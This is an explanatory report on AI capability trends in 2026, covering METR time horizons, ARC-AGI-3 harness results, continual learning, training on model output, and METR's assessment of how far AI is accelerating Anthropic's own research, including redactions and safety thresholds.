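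In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether a doubling of the time horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian estimated from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which took place above 30 minutes.

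Forecasters have had trouble predicting how fast time horizons will grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original guess, so Cotra may have read too much into one noisy measurement.

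Some individual results go far beyond the horizon. In the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to solve a task in MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. The two organisations believe the task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. Clark also notes that AI could not yet solve the hardest tasks in the set.

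METR found similar exponential growth in fields outside software, but the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a horizon of a day in one field might have a horizon of only minutes in another. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests check it.

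### Games without instructions

Unlike METR's tasks, ARC-AGI-3 comes without instructions. François Chollet's organisation ARC Prize launched this set of turn-based computer games in March 2026, and the player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities this requires: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, choosing a goal, and planning a route to it, with corrections along the way.

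Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Each action gives a player more experience of the game, so this baseline shows how quickly people learn, which Chollet thinks a test of intelligence should measure.

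In March the leading models scored under 1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on non-public games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve a game, but between requests the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long histories.

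| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result and come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The setting hardly affects the score with OpenAI's features.

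The parameters are the same in both columns, so the model must be able to work out nearly all of the games. With the standard harness, it loses its reasoning after each request and keeps only its notes. It then has to work out again whatever the notes leave out, which takes more computation and more moves. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

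People disagree about which column is fair. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. But the Provider Adapter arguably puts the model in the same position as the human players, who didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The harness can't account for all of the improvement since March, because Astra scored far above earlier models even with its notes alone.

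Astra's notes are also evidence about whether language models build world models. In one game it invented a shorthand for the state of the board and for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other models have written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise. Researchers needed probes to find the Othello board in a network's activations, but anyone can read Astra's account of the rules in its notes. Another harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra run its own code. In a maze game, Astra used it to write programs that found routes, modelled moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened.

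With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. Astra was much less cost-efficient. A run on the full set cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

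ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. People running a company or a research project can't rely on any of these conditions.

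### Judgment without quick feedback

METR added some of these less tidy tasks to its November update. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested.

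The models are improving on the judgment tasks too. A year earlier, METR had rated the models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But METR has too few of these tasks to fit a trend yet. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish, because nobody can check the answers automatically and experts may disagree about them.

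The gap most likely comes from how developers train agents. Someone who picks a research direction may wait a year to learn whether it was a good choice, and even then can't know how the alternatives would have turned out. No simulated environment can give a model thousands of attempts at making such a choice. Missing context is another possible reason. METR's staff know which evaluations METR already has and what went wrong with the last ones, while a model starts with only what its instructions contain.

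Missing context also affects ordinary office work, where agents do much worse than their time horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, Naam found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

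These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, not from METR's tests of those models. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code may need 16 minutes for something that would take a newcomer an hour or two. Staff may also ask for things that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, these factors would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 33, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

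*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller test, in which six models were given real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

### The case that language models lack agency

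In early 2025, the writer Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* that language models had no real agency and that no known way of improving them would lead to AGI. Ruthenis defined genuine agency as staying on target even after a task has become far more complex than anything the model had memorised at the start. By this standard, Ruthenis considered models still as "terrible" as in the days of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Programming agents broke down in complex projects, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops that they escaped only by accident. Ruthenis argued that models seemed to improve because they had memorised more templates, which let them "fool people for longer".

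This is wrong about AI in late 2026. Agents have reached a time horizon of a day, finished the MirrorCode task and helped to translate a 500,000-line program, which they could not have done if they got lost in complex code. They have also finished unfamiliar games in half the usual number of moves, which they would not have done if they escaped from loops only by accident.

The models may simply have more templates, which is harder to rule out. Ruthenis thought that people underestimate how many solutions are in the training data, and predicted that agents would fail outside environments they had practised in. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test this well because ARC Prize keeps some of them private. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on similar games, since others in the series are public. But if a template lets a model learn games with new rules in fewer actions than people need, it is close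 to what most people mean by a general skill.

Ruthenis also argued that if language models had even a seed of agency, AutoGPT would have brought it out. AutoGPT was a simple harness (software built around a model) from early 2023 that ran a model in a loop. More elaborate harnesses had added almost nothing, which Ruthenis took as further evidence that the models had no agency. The ARC-AGI-3 results contradict both parts of this argument. Astra solved most of the test with a very plain harness, and a better one raised its score by at least 36 points. AutoGPT's failure was therefore evidence only about the models of 2023.

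Ruthenis did not expect longer reasoning to lead to "math being solved", but wrote that if it did, the essay's other predictions might no longer hold. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics. Ruthenis also mostly expected AI to beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, so high scores there don't count against the essay's predictions. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations counts against them, because Ruthenis predicted that reports of AI producing innovations on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

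Ruthenis also criticised METR's tasks for being cleaner than real work, and METR acknowledges that they are. Another of the essay's predictions was that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", and that any benefits in other fields would be limited. This has held up fairly well. The tests of judgment, Epoch AI's office tasks and the data from OpenAI and Google all show models doing worse where success is hard to check, but they don't show that models have stopped improving there. On METR's evaluation-design task, which no program can mark, Opus 5.5 earned a borderline pass about a year after earlier models had clearly failed.

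## Self-improvement: learning from use, from its own output and through AI research

An agent's parameters don't change while it spends a day repairing a shop's website. If it can navigate the code the next day, that is because the harness saved notes. A programmer who did this work for a year, by contrast, would become much better at it.

Self-improvement is an AI's contribution to making itself or its successors more capable. The term covers three processes with little in common.

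| Process | What goes in | What changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Experience with users and tasks | Notes, or the model's parameters | Finding the right note, or keeping old knowledge intact |
| Training on its own output | Problems and answers that a model writes | The parameters of that model or a later one | The quality of the check on the answers |
| AI doing AI research | Code, experiments and ideas from current models | The next model and the software that trains it | Computing power, slow experiments and judgment |

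### Notes, retrieval and very long inputs

Suppose the shop's programmer tells the agent that the code stores prices in pence. The agent writes this in a file, and the harness adds the file to the model's input every morning. Once the notes are too long to include in full, software searches them for those relevant to each new request, which developers call retrieval. The software turns the request and each note into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's.

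A note works immediately and can't damage anything else the model knows. The programmer can also read it, correct it or delete it. But it helps only if the search finds it. A note that a customer is allergic to nuts may not come up when the customer asks for a pesto recipe. Notes also hold facts better than skills, which is why it's hard to learn tennis from a book. Even good notes leave things out, which is why GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept only its notes between requests.

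Another option is to keep the whole history in the model's input. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strong working memory to imitate a long-term one. They consider it impractical over weeks or months. An assistant that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day reaches an input limit of a million tokens in ten days.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested long-term storage separately from working memory. Their tasks include recalling the gist of a story or film, remembering when and where something happened, repeating a short sequence exactly after a delay, and carrying out a newly learned procedure on hearing its name. Long-term storage was the only one of the ten domains in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero.

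### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A system could instead store what it learns in its parameters, as it did during its original training. The difficulty shows up even in a model with two parameters:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both parameters start at 1, and the model has learned one fact, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It must then learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training on the new fact raises w₁ from 1 to 3. This corrects the new answer but changes the old one from 2 to 4. The two facts are compatible, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 gives the right answer to both. Training missed this solution because it used only the new fact, so the error on the old one had no effect on the updates.

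Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is to keep training on old examples alongside the new ones, which in this case leads to the solution that fits both. OpenAI did something similar with InstructGPT, mixing in ordinary next-token prediction to recover abilities that the new training had weakened. But training on old examples requires keeping the old data and processing it again whenever the model learns something.

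Another remedy is a penalty for moving parameters away from their old values. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new fact, w₁ stops at 2. The model then answers 2 instead of 3 on the new fact and 3 instead of 2 on the old one, so it has half learned the new fact and half forgotten the old one. A developer can also freeze the original parameters and train a small added set. That keeps the original model intact, but other customers don't benefit from what the model learns through one customer's added parameters.

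Another reason for developers to be cautious is that they test a model before releasing it, and if the model keeps changing after release, it is no longer quite the one they tested.

### Continual learning after GPT-5

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott sorted the gaps between GPT-5 and AGI by the kind of advance each would take. They thought ordinary engineering would close nearly all of them. But they expected continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after deployment, to need a breakthrough about as big as OpenAI's first reasoning models, though smaller than the transformer. Khoja, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition of AGI, estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

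Systems got much better at learning within a single task the following year. Astra finished most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline, without any change to its parameters. So it is no longer plausible that a model with fixed parameters can't learn anything new. But the games don't test whether the system could still play them a month later, which depends on what the harness has saved.

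Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2025 that the two approaches might merge, with developers training a model to learn better from its input and perhaps also updating its parameters while it works. Meanwhile, developers can include new material when they train each new model. This is a slow way of learning from use, and it happens in the company's data centre rather than in the product. It also raises the question of how much of that material the model can write itself.

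### Training on its own output

Suppose a model writes a million answers and then trains on all of them, right and wrong. On average it learns nothing. Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives to an answer x, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which training moves the parameters. Averaged over the model's own answers, that direction is

Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters, so the pushes toward some answers and away from others cancel out.

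In practice, a model trains on a limited sample, which can omit rare material by chance. If a word appears in 1% of the texts a model generates, the probability that a sample of 100 texts lacks it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A new model trained only on those 100 texts can't learn the word. If developers keep training each new model only on the previous model's output, rare words and unusual facts permanently disappear.

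In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the decline was minor. The experiment shows the risk of replacing human text with unfiltered model output, but it did not test adding checked output to human text.

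The check is what brings in new information. Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of problems right, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.80

The model can therefore train on a set of answers of which 80% are correct, far better than its own average. On harder problems, where the model is right only 2% of the time, only 16% of the answers the same checker accepts are correct. A checker that is good enough for routine work can be useless on problems the model can rarely solve, which is where developers most want new training data. Proof checkers and program tests work well because they accept very few wrong answers.

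Agreement among a model's own answers is a weaker check. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was right more often when the researchers took its most common answer, so a model could learn by training on that answer. But if it usually makes the same mistake, it will train on the mistake.

Models can also write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model made up small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will output, and then tried to solve them. A computer ran each program to get the true answer. The model earned a reward for solving puzzles, and also for inventing them:

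reward for a puzzle = 1 − (share of attempts that solve it), or 0 if no attempt does

A puzzle scores 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, and zero if it is impossible or the model always solves it. This keeps the puzzles near the limit of what the model can do. The model practised only on code but improved at both code and mathematics. However, the computer still supplied every answer, and no computer can supply the answer to a question such as "Which of these companies should we buy?"

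### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same principle to research. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the system improves a program:

1. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it, for example by its speed.
2. Software picks some of the best versions so far and shows them to Google's Gemini models.
3. The models suggest changes to the code.
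4. The scoring program runs the new version, and the software saves the version with its score.

The software then goes back to the second step and can repeat the cycle thousands of times. The method can work even if most suggestions are useless, because the scoring program throws out the failures and the next round builds on the successes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and faster code for an operation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

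The saving on Gemini is literally self-improvement, because Gemini models helped to speed up the training of later ones, but it is small. Ten such savings in a row would cut training time by less than 10%. The method also needs a score that is quick to compute. Timing a piece of code takes seconds, but scoring a new recipe for training a large model requires training a model with it.

Newer models are far better at speeding up code. Anthropic tests each of its models internally on how much faster it can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The gains are probably much smaller on the code for a company's real training runs, because engineers have usually optimised it already.

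### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a job used to take one year, and automation makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. The part that people still do takes 1 − f years, and the automated part takes f/s years. With f = 0.9 and s = 10, the total is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, so the job is done about 5.3 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with many processors.

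| Share of work automated | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people do, the remaining 10% takes up more than half of the total time. However fast AI becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed tenfold unless AI also takes over more of the work.

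The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they don't. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try many more. These extra experiments don't shorten any existing task, and they may be very valuable or may not have been worth running.

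### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The figure that made headlines was that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

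IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the method. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous and more than 90% as collaboration or higher.

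This means that one copy of Claude was rating another, so an error they share would go unnoticed. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If most tasks were already just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement would move many of them over it at once. The 26% also can't be used directly in the bottleneck formula, which requires the share of working time and the speed at which AI does that work.

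Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The easiest tasks were probably automated first, so a forecast that extends the early growth is likely to predict automation too early unless the models also improve faster.

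### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can automate much of its work without making better models any sooner. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, therefore tried to measure the rate of progress itself. It published the result on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

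Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR's graph shows a recent rate of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR placed each model at the date when most of Anthropic's employees could use it. This matters because an unreleased model may help with research for months before outsiders hear of it, if they ever do.

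The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions, such as the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

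### A faster trend or a single jump

The graph could also show one big jump. Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might simply have used much more compute for it. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to its usual trend. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue for a single jump from the public models alone. The unreleased models' scores are evidence against it because they keep rising steeply afterwards.

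There may have been both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That is less than 1.9 but still a large acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, although METR hasn't made all its reasons public.

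METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled overall, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

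### What Anthropic removed

Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said it aimed to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered to them. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

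Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. This is believable, since a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals. Outsiders still have reason to be cautious because of the timing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress.

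But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower number. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

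In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, reads the public findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In a filing to investors, Anthropic itself said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

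### Why people can be ten times faster and progress only twice as fast

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI speeds them up.

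Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines a day as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic would have to be just as happy if it gave up AI completely and every employee instead got four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much at the time.

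Cotra works backwards from METR's finding and gets an even larger number. A model's overall capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Let c be the growth rate of compute and a the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Total progress is a + c. If it doubles while c stays the same, the new rate for algorithms must be

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

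which is 2 + c/a times the old one. If compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, that is 2.5, and if they contributed equally it is 3. To allow for doubt about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own work with experiments, which also need compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × experiment compute)

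If compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (the square of 2 to 3). Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a factor of about 10, and compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

The estimate is close to the result of the Slack polls, but this is weaker support than it looks because the estimate depends heavily on an exponent that Cotra chose for simplicity. Her exponent of 0.5 gives a range of 4 to 9. An exponent of 0.7, which makes labour matter more than experiments, gives 2.7 to 4.8, and an exponent of 0.3 gives 10 to 39. Cotra also stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

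### Will the loop speed up?

Cotra worries that the process will compound. Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz expects something similar. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The same equation also gives the main reason for doubt. If AI makes research labour another ten times as productive but the company has no more compute for experiments, discovery speeds up by √10, or about 3.2 times. Whether research keeps speeding up depends on how much harder each new discovery is. For example, if one round of progress quadruples effective labour, the rate of discovery doubles. Research then still speeds up by a third if the next round of ideas is 1.5 times as hard to find, but slows down by a third if it is three times as hard.

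Training runs also take time. Suppose a new model takes 120 days of research and 60 days of training. Making research ten times as fast would shorten the cycle from 180 days to 72, and instant research would shorten it only to 60. Even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder.

Better algorithms make compute a less rigid limit because they get more out of the same chips. A discovery that halves the compute needed to train a model also lets researchers run twice as many experiments of the same size, or finish a 60-day run in 30 days. Sceptics reply that results from small experiments don't always hold for large models, so someone eventually has to do a large run to find out.

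Models are weaker at judgment than at tasks that a program can check. METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life", according to Globaia. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Sceptics consider this skill a bottleneck, and Claude improved at it quickly, but choosing the next step within a project is easier to test than choosing which project to start.

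The doubters' recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The doubters could still be right about the following year, since a process can double in speed and then reach a limit. Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, a gain that developers can make only once.

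The evidence so far suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research significantly at one leading company, Anthropic. Whether the research will keep accelerating is an open question. The most useful evidence would be data on how Anthropic's experiments, compute and staff time limit one another. METR saw some of this data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

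## Whether these capabilities are separate: what benchmark scores show

A model that plans well usually also answers science questions well and writes good code. Planning, agency and the other capabilities might therefore be different names for one ability, or developers might be improving several abilities at once. Researchers investigate this by looking for patterns in the scores of many models across many benchmarks.

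### Finding shared dimensions in a table

The usual method is principal component analysis. It looks for a few weighted sums of the test scores that account for most of the differences between models. Here are some invented scores, in per cent:

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Programming agent | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
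| D | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

The first step is to subtract each test's average (60, 40, 50 and 30), which leaves only the differences between models. Model D, for example, is 10 points above average on science and mathematics and 20 points above on the two agent tests. The squares of all sixteen differences from average add up to 2,400, which measures the total variation in the table.

The analysis then finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here, each test gets a weight of 0.5. Model D scores 0.5 × (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) = 30, and A, B and C score −30, −10 and 10. The squares of these four scores add up to 2,000, so the first component explains 2,000 / 2,400 = 83% of the variation. Every test has a positive weight, so a researcher would probably call this component general capability.

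The second component must be uncorrelated with the first and explain as much of the remaining variance as possible. Its weights are −0.5 each for science and mathematics and 0.5 for each agent test. Models A and D score 10, B and C score −10, and the component explains the remaining 17% of the variance. A is the weakest model overall, but it scores as high as D on this component because it is better at agent tasks than its general level would suggest.

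The analysis produces only the weights, and people have to interpret them. A researcher might name the second component "agency", but if one company had made A and D and another had made B and C, "made by the first company" would describe it just as well. The analysis also produces components from random numbers, so researchers often compare their results with those from random tables of the same size, a check known as parallel analysis.

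### General capability and "Claudiness"

When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why one model so often leads on such different tests, using a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

The first component explained about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

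The second component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
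| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

At first, the component seemed to identify models that were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Then a colleague of the analyst said, "it's Claude". The five highest scorers on the component were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. GPT-5 was at the bottom alongside the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which is possible because the component excludes a model's overall capability.

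This makes the second component poor evidence for a separate ability called agency. Being good at acting over many steps shouldn't make a model worse at understanding video, so the combination looks more like a result of one company's priorities. Another reason for caution is that most models hadn't taken every test. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases in the data, which can strengthen patterns already there.

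### One number for each model

Since one dimension explains so much, Epoch AI also combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

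The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out.

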